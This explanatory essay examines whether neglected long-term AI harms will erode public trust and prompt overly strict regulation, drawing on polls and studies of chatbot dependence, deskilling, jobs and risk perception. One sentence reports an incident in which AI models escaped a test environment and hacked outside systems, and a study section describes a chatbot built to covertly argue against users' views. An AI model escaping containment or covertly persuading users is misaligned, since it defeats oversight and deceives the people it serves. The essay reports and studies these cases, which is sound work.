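# Unaddressed long-term harms of AI, public confidence and the demand for strict controls

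## The argument and the state of public opinion on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause sudden harm, as when a driverless car hits somebody, and harm that takes years to show. For example, jobs may disappear a few at a time, or students may never learn a skill because they always relied on a chatbot for it. A common argument for dealing with the slow harms early is mainly political. The argument is that if companies and governments do nothing about them, the public will find out, lose confidence and demand stricter controls than the harms warrant. Finding and repairing the harms early should prevent this.

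Taken apart, that comes to five claims:

1. Some harm from AI goes unaddressed.
2. When people discover the harm, their trust falls.
3. People whose trust has fallen want stricter controls.
4. Legislators and regulators turn that demand into law.
5. The law is stricter than the harm warrants.

The proposed remedy, early monitoring and remediation, is supposed to break the chain at its start. Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the argument as a whole is weaker than it sounds. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The claims can also fail separately. For example, a legislature can ignore a majority for years, and a strict law may be the right response to the harm.

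Some of these words have looser meanings in everyday use. Public confidence, or public trust, means the public's willingness to rely on a technology and on those who make and oversee it. A long-term harm appears late, builds up gradually or falls thinly on many people, as opposed to a sudden accident. Monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's effects after its release. Remediation covers stopping a harm, correcting its cause, compensating the people affected and accounting for what happened. A restrictive control forbids or halts a technology or a use of it, as a ban, a moratorium or an age limit does. A rule that lets a company sell its product on condition that it runs safety tests is not restrictive in this sense. (Most polls ask about "regulation", which covers both.)

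### Who makes the argument, and to what end

Much of this argument appears in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*, a commentary Darrell West wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, in May 2025. The industry was in a strong political position at the time. Congress was considering a ten-year halt to state AI regulation, and President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. West pointed to documented harms, including chatbots that invent facts and facial recognition that is less accurate for non-white faces. He predicted that as such harms accumulate, "the political tides will turn and people will demand action", as they had with cars, television and the internet.

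In West's account, policymakers respond to the public with rules based on documented evidence, and the backlash (a broad turn of opinion that brings pressure for controls) works as a correction. He does not claim that the law will be too strict. He wants more regulation than the United States had in 2025, and he tells companies that being open about AI's problems is in their own long-term interest. His history is also thin, because he mentions the earlier technologies only in passing.

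*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (March 2025) centers on the fear of excessive regulation. The article, published jointly by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a security think tank, and the online journal Just Security, compares AI with nuclear power, which lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The full text at Just Security warns that one large AI disaster could build support for "overly burdensome regulation" and let China pull ahead. The article opposes a reported plan to dismiss 500 staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, home of the government's AI Safety Institute. It calls for light oversight, with expert staff to test the most advanced models, crisis plans, and a central system for reporting harms and near misses, so that lawmakers can aim narrow safeguards at known risks instead of passing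 blanket rules.

West thought AI was already causing harm, while the CNAS piece held that it had not yet caused significant and widespread harm. The trigger described in the CNAS piece is a single catastrophe, which is a poor fit for long-term harm because such harm may never produce one event that the public remembers. The nuclear comparison, if it holds, therefore applies primarily to accidents.

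*The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, an essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns of a backlash driven by slower grievances. It opens with a Texas town where crews are building power plants for data centres, and with video game developers who lost their jobs. It cites the antinuclear movement of the 1970s and the opposition to genetic engineering as precedents. The essay calls for narrower public subsidies, published figures and independent audits on what AI costs and delivers, and demonstrations that solve ordinary people's problems. These proposals have little to do with repairing harm. They rest on the view that people resent AI because they get so little from it. If that is right, a company could monitor and repair every harm it caused and still face a backlash.

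A related British argument keeps the incentive to build public confidence but drops the threat of strict controls. The subtitle of *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a paper by Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) for the Tony Blair Institute, gives its aim as building public trust to accelerate adoption. Readers who share that aim will call a law too strict more readily than West would.

### Confidence in the technology, the companies and the government

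"Trust in AI" can mean trust in the machines, in the companies that make them or in the government that is supposed to oversee them, and the three do not rise and fall together. *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59%, the same as in 2024.

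The share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans without it fell from 70% to 61%. In between, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. It is hard to think of any harm from AI that would push the two parties in opposite directions, so the trust people report in the regulator probably reflects, in good part, their opinion of whoever is in office.

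Trust in AI depends heavily on the task. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked 3,510 adults in June which tasks they would trust AI to do. Customer service was chosen by 27% and government decision-making by 4%, while 32% chose none. AI companies are no more trusted in Britain than in America. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, against an average of 47% across 32 countries. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants.

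People tend not to choose industry or politicians to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to do it. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%; AI companies got 21%. In the same October report, two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation of AI. Most Americans therefore want more regulation, even though 67% doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want controls simply because they trust whoever would impose them.

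### The polls in 2026

The longest American survey series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. For the latest reading, published in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June.

| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
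|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Public concern about AI rose mostly in one jump, between 2022 and 2023, and then stayed roughly level, though people often describe it as a steady rise. During the level period, concern rose among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and fell among those aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%.

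Wording has a limited effect on the results of such polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depends on the answers offered, because many people choose a middle option when there is one, as 37% did in Pew's survey. Roser also notes that Pew's 2021 question included a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". The 2022 figure is almost the same as the 2021 one, so the older wording probably does not explain the later jump. He excluded polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be badly wrong, and this caution also applies to several of the British polls below.

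The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Pew had found nearly the same overall share, 63%, saying "too quickly" in February. When the AP-NORC poll asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither.

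Support for regulation is high and seems to be growing. Navigator Research put it at 66% in October 2026, six points higher than in December 2025, with 12% wanting less regulation. Over the same period, the share of people who placed AI among the top five issues they want the president and Congress to deal with rose from 7% to 21%, still far below the 61% for inflation and the cost of living. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But safety standards are conditions on a product, and none of these figures measures support for a ban.

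British opinion of AI has also become more negative. According to the ONS, 38% of adults in Great Britain saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, while 13% saw more benefits than risks. The share who saw more risks had been 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, so the whole rise came after the American jump had ended. The share who expect AI to benefit them personally hardly changed (38% in late 2023, 36% now), but the share who disagree nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%, as fewer people gave a neutral answer.

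King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 66% of the 2,000 British adults surveyed by Opinium in April wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slows development. The researchers behind the survey interpreted the public's wishes differently. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at the college, took the findings to mean that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", while Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, saw an instinct to move more carefully. Respondents who agreed with the statement on regulation may have held either view.

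People in English-speaking countries are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. A median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% in South Korea. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Ipsos, which worded its question differently, found in 2026 that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous and 29% excited, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across 32 countries.

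### Using AI without trusting it

People use AI products despite these concerns. Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though the earlier question was slightly different. About a quarter of adults used them daily in 2026. Concern stayed flat over roughly the same period. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but they are also the most likely to expect it to harm society. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the public uses AI every week. Ipsos found that half of Britons say they use AI tools they don't fully trust.

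People who use AI often tend to view it more favorably. Navigator Research found that 40% of frequent users are more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who rarely or never use it. But 62% of frequent users still want more regulation. After polling 1,287 British adults in December 2025, YouGov concluded that exposure to AI had not built trust.

This makes public confidence hard to measure, because willingness to rely on a technology shows both in what people do and in what they tell pollsters, and the two disagree. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure, since some people use AI because an employer expects it. In the King's College London survey, 48% would rather avoid AI, while 43% expect to use it. There are also signs that people are drawing back. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% deliberately limit how much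 AI they use, largely for privacy and security reasons. A loss of confidence might look like this for a long time, with people using AI a little less and checking it more before anyone stopped altogether.

### Why opinion levels do not show their causes

It is tempting to read the 52% as the middle of the chain, with harms behind it and strict laws ahead. The timing gives little support to that reading. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) dates the one sudden movement in world opinion to the arrival of ChatGPT, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and reports little change since. That is when most people first met the technology. If the discovery of harms were the main driver, one would expect American concern to have kept rising as the documented harms piled up after 2023, and overall it did not. (It may be that everyone open to persuasion had already moved.)

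Several other causes would produce the same numbers. People may be reacting to losses they expect rather than losses they have discovered. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI will mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Money worries may also contribute. Navigator Research found that 49% of people uneasy about their own finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of the economically confident. In Britain, Ipsos suggests that enthusiasm may have fallen because AI has not lived up to the hype. The British figures also partly reflect people making up their minds, since "don't know" answers on risks and benefits fell from 12% to 5% between 2023 and 2026.

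The recent rise in American demand for regulation is also hard to interpret. CNAS has noted that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems. The share of Americans who call AI a top priority nearly doubled between August and October. The incident may have contributed, but a midterm election campaign was under way in the same months, and the incident was in any case a sudden event rather than a long-term harm.

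To attribute a loss of confidence to a particular harm, researchers have to survey the same people before and after the harm is discovered, or tell a randomly chosen group about it and compare them with people who weren't told. Pew could use its panel for the first method, since panel members agree to take surveys regularly, but its published trend only compares totals from year to year.

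## Why long-term harms go unaddressed

The argument about backlash starts from a harm that nobody addresses. Accidents seldom go unaddressed for long, because a crash has a victim, a time and place, and a vehicle that investigators can examine. A slow harm may have none of these. Four features of slow harms explain most of the neglect: they are delayed, they accumulate, they are spread over many people, and they are hard to attribute.

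### Four causes of neglect

When a product's harms take years to appear, it can spread widely before anyone notices them. Suppose a harm takes five years to appear and the number of users doubles every year. When the first users begin to suffer, 32 times as many people are using the product (2⁵ = 32), and nearly all of them started recently. If the damage is done at first use, new cases will keep appearing for five years even if the company withdraws the product that day. ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody has observed what ten years of daily chatbot use does to a person.

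Harm that builds up slowly is hard for the person suffering it to notice. Someone who lost 1% of a skill every month would hardly notice the change in any one month, but would have lost about 30% after three years (0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70). The company can also overlook this kind of harm, because many safeguards look for dangerous content in individual conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living with AI Companions* that these safeguards can miss risks that come from a pattern of use. For example, a chatbot might harm someone by replacing most of their evenings with friends over a year, even though a single evening spent talking to it does no harm.

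When a harm is spread across many people, each person loses too little to have a reason to complain. If a product costs ten million people $10 each, the total loss is $100 million, but it makes no sense for any of them to hire a lawyer over $10. A factory that did the same total damage to a hundred neighbors would face a hundred claims for a million dollars each. Some people don't even know they've been harmed. A graduate who doesn't get an interview because a firm chose to use AI and hire fewer juniors knows only that the application went unanswered.

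Attribution is hardest when the harm was common before the product existed. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a rare cancer with few other causes, so doctors could trace many cases back to it. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but a lung tumor caused by asbestos looks much like one caused by smoking. The slow harms that people suspect AI of causing are mostly like the lung cancer. Loneliness, unemployment and weak skills all have many other causes. (The dispute over social media and teenagers has dragged on for the same reason.)

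The features that keep a slow harm unaddressed also tend to keep it undiscovered, and people can't lose confidence over a harm they never hear of. This is a problem for the argument about backlash. For neglected harms to cause a backlash, they would have to stay hidden long enough to grow, then become visible and have a culprit the public can name. People could also blame AI before there is evidence of harm, but that would have little to do with neglected harm.

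### Who holds the evidence

An AI company has records, mostly unavailable to outsiders, of how long people talk to its chatbot, what they tell it and whether they come back. If the company studies those records and finds harm, publishing the result may bring lawsuits, new rules and lost customers, while a competitor that never looked avoids these consequences. Disclosure mostly benefits other people. A company therefore has reason to keep quiet about any harm it finds, and to avoid looking for it.

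*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index of how much the major AI developers disclose. The developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, but only 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release. This lack of disclosure limits what outside researchers can learn. Zhang and colleagues followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, but could not find out whether the company had changed its chatbots during that time.

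The same California report uses tobacco as its example of suppressed evidence, though it says it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. By the early 1950s, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Many doctors had already noticed the pattern in their patients, but statistical methods good enough to confirm it were new. The tobacco companies' own research also confirmed the danger, yet one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research organizations that would call for more studies.

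The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each pack warning that smoking may be hazardous to health. Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. The federal rule overrode tougher efforts by the states.

Outside researchers found the link between smoking and cancer without seeing the tobacco companies' files. The companies' campaign still helped them delay the official finding until roughly a decade after there was good evidence, and then get a mild first rule. Lawsuits later exposed the internal documents, and in 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

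Tobacco is good evidence that a slow harm can go unaddressed long after scientists have found it. It does little to support the idea that neglect leads to excessive law, because the first law was far weaker than the harm warranted. It also shows why a company may not act on a warning about its long-term interest. The settlement came 44 years after the industry's 1954 campaign, and few executives plan that far ahead.

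Despite the incentive to stay silent, OpenAI worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a trial of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and together they published unfavorable results. But OpenAI was free to decline, and companies with the most to hide will reveal the least as long as such research is voluntary.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Full disclosure would not solve a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples is the car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By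 the time the larger problems became clear, people had built their towns and working lives around driving.

The internet is a partial example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other, so its security was weak. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes in a single year, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet moved into commercial use, and they became very hard to remove. But experts knew about the danger early, so more monitoring would not have been enough.

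AI gets harder to control partly because the number of developers grows. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Nobody can recall the copies, and a small team can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

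The dilemma describes a tendency that people sometimes escape. The United States made seat belts compulsory in new cars in 1968, decades after cars became common. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society can also adapt to a technology, as in Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths without removing the cars. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping other options open. A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers is fairly easy to correct, since the company can change it for every user overnight, but a profession that has stopped training its juniors is much harder to put right.

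### Emotional dependence on chatbots

None of the slow harms of AI that researchers have studied most closely is established yet. A harm is best called established when well-controlled studies agree on it, suspected when credible evidence points to it but other causes could still explain that evidence, and contested when good studies disagree.

Discussions of emotional dependence usually start with the OpenAI and MIT trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave each person a text version or one of two voices, and told each to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after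 adjusting for their starting levels. The link with daily use was stronger for dependence (regression coefficient 0.10) than for loneliness (0.03).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomized the voice and topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly for other reasons may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier. Use was light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The randomized topics had small, mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

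*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games proved to have been more habit-forming. This is some evidence against the view that AI companions are inherently addictive, although three weeks is short for a harm that is supposed to build up over years.

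Zhang and colleagues studied a longer period, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again after about a year. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Through this route, someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later, a difference too small for anyone to feel. Those who used chatbots more also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between later use and well-being.

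But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same second survey, so they can't tell which came first. People may have dropped their friends for a chatbot, turned to a chatbot after losing friends, or both. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people took up AI companions because they were lonely and became more isolated as they used them. Zhang and colleagues also lost 63% of their participants, and the most intensive users were less likely to return. They corrected for this statistically, but such corrections have limits.

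Emotional dependence is a suspected harm. Studies have found only very small average effects so far, but a few people could still be seriously harmed, and these studies could easily have missed them.

### Loss of skill

The most cited evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI for some procedures. It compares colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced AI and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

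A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, and it would be surprisingly quick for a long-term harm. But something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the finding as a signal that needs testing. The same review cites a randomized trial in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Even if doctors lose some skill, patients could still be better off overall while the AI is in use.

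A Norwegian trial has since tested whether the loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
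|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Six doctors got worse and five improved, which is about what chance would produce.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial is also too small to settle the matter. Measured in odds, the Polish fall was about 27%, while the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

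Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors in Poland after their training and found that those who had learned with AI did better without it, but six is a very small sample. Researchers suspect that doctors lose skill while they rely on AI, but disagree about whether the loss lasts. Colonoscopy is also a narrow visual task, so these results are weak evidence about whether students who rely on chatbots learn to write.

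### Early-career jobs

Most Americans already expect AI to cost jobs. The best-known evidence that it has begun to do so is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers from before ChatGPT's release until July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself instead of helping a person do it.

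The economists compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the result. The main objection is that other events at the time could have hurt junior programmers more than senior ones at the same firm. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. The pattern remained when the economists excluded technology companies and computer jobs, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

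Broader measures show much less. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), a Budget Lab at Yale study, found no clear disruption in the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found average effects on pay and hours close to zero.

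These findings can all be true, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and a firm that stops hiring juniors barely changes a national average. The harm to early-career workers is therefore contested, and it has all four features of a neglected harm. Most people already believe in it, though economists have not settled its cause.

### Covert persuasion

Some suspected slow harms turn out to be small when measured. Many people fear that chatbots could gradually shift their users' political views, and short experiments give them reason to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But the participants had agreed to a conversation meant to persuade them.

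*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested gradual persuasion by a chatbot, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

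This is probably because people seldom bring up economic policy with chatbots and can change the subject when they do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the effects seen in experiments have not shown up in real politics. One experiment on one policy can't rule out larger effects over several years, and a one-point shift could decide a close election. Without random assignment, nobody would have detected the shift, because ordinary polls vary by more than a point by chance.

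## How the discovery of a harm lowers trust

The second claim in the argument is that people lose trust once they discover a harm. But people often hear about harmful products and go on trusting most of them. How far trust falls, and for how long, depends a lot on what people believed beforehand and on whether somebody hid the harm.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

In the 1970s and 1980s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. His paper *Perception of risk* (1987) summed up this work and placed the hazards along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The other is how unknown a hazard seems, which is high when it is new, hard to observe and slow to do its damage. Two hazards that kill the same number of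 people can therefore cause very different amounts of worry.

The slow harms that people suspect AI of causing are new, hard to see and delayed, so they should seem unknown. But most of them probably inspire little dread, since few people picture a catastrophe when they hear, for example, that doctors may be losing a skill.

Slovic also noticed that people treat an accident as information about future risk. What they infer from it is its signal value, which can be high even when the accident did little damage. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond their families and friends, because trains are well understood, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if it suggests that the operators don't understand the reactor.

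In March 2018, for example, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and news outlets around the world reported it. Stanford CIS (2018), a center for internet law, pointed out that about 100 other people died in American crashes the same day. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death, and self-driving cars had driven far less than that, so one death was little evidence of how safe they were.

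High signal value is not always a mistake, though, because a single early death could be evidence about safety. Suppose, for illustration, that automated cars had driven 10 million miles by the time of the death. If they were exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death by that point would have been about 10% (1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 0.095). The death is therefore modest evidence that they were more dangerous, and it was reasonable for people to worry a bit more.

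### How alarm spreads

Slovic then joined a group led by the geographer Roger Kasperson, studying why some small accidents have enormous consequences. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) compared society to a stereo receiver. News of an event passes through scientists, journalists, campaign groups, government agencies and friends, and each can turn the volume up or down. People's responses then have effects of their own, such as lost sales or new rules, which other people interpret in turn.

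Their main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the escaped radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. But the media covered the accident heavily, including a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Public opposition to nuclear power grew, regulators tightened their rules, and the company that owned the plant was ruined. Operators around the world also began shutting down and restarting their reactors more often for safety checks. Those are the riskiest phases of operation, so some of the precautions may have added to the danger.

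The accident may even have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. This is spillover, a loss of trust that spreads from one product, company or regulator to others. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. Rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25% for every producer.

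Something similar happened to self-driving cars. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analyzed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after two fatal crashes in March 2018, one involving Uber and the other Tesla. Negative tweets about Uber rose from 19% to 30% of the total, while negative tweets about self-driving technology in general rose from 14% to 46%. The technology seems to have suffered more than the company that ran the car. (People who tweet about a crash are hardly a random sample, and Uber already had a reputation for other things.)

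If spillover is strong, a careful AI company gains less than it might expect from repairing its own harms, because a competitor's negligence can still lower public confidence in it. That weakens each company's incentive to act early and strengthens the case for rules that bind all of them.

The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that attracted little public interest. Radon and smoking do their damage over decades, so public concern about slow harms is not necessarily amplified.

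Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, object that nobody can test the theory because it has too many interacting parts and relies too much on metaphor. They also argue that words like "amplification" imply that somebody knows the right level of concern. The argument that a backlash could produce laws stricter than the harm warrants has the same difficulty. Bearth and Siegrist also found little evidence of a general collapse in trust. Surveys show that trust in governments rises and falls, and that trust in scientists has been fairly stable.

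### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Participants in his study read 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some favorable and some unfavorable, and rated how much each would change their trust in the managers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) report a reanalysis of all the answers, in which unfavorable statements lowered trust by an average of 4.73 on a scale from −7 to +7 and favorable ones raised it by 3.07.

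Slovic thought this was partly because bad news comes as distinct events, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good news is often vague. For example, journalists rarely report a day of safe operation at a power plant.

But the participants were only predicting their own reactions, and many people disliked nuclear power to begin with. Later researchers suspected that the bad news had more effect because people already believed it. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry remained less trusting than others after both good and bad news. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared nuclear power with the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favorably. The asymmetry was weaker for the pharmaceutical industry, and learning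 of a good company policy affected trust more than learning of a bad one.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear prior views interpreted news to fit those views, but bad news still affected people in the middle more than good news did.

AI is probably closer to nuclear power than to medicines in this respect, since many Americans already view it with concern. Those who are equally concerned and excited resemble the undecided people in the British survey. So the asymmetry principle may well hold for AI, but bad news will often confirm existing distrust rather than create it.

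Real accidents also tend to change opinion less than the word "destroy" suggests. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 km from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and they questioned them again afterwards. Although few accidents have been more frightening, opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes were still a good guide to their later ones.

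### The Tempe crash

The best evidence on AI again comes from a coincidence of timing. Researchers had begun an online survey about self-driving cars about two weeks before 18 March 2018, when a car that Uber was testing in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. She was probably the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The survey continued until 30 April and reached 1,409 American adults.

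*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports that people's general impression of automated vehicles, trust in them, acceptance of them and sense of their safety all fell significantly after the crash. The first three recovered in about a month, but perceived safety had not recovered when the survey ended, six weeks after the crash.

Six weeks is too short to tell whether the loss of perceived safety was permanent. The fatal Tesla crash also happened during the survey, so the results may reflect both events.

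The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organization, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid to ride (%) |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| December 2017 | 63 |
| April 2018 | 73 |
| Early 2019 | 71 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| 2023 | 68 |
| 2024 | 66 |
| 2025 | about 60 |

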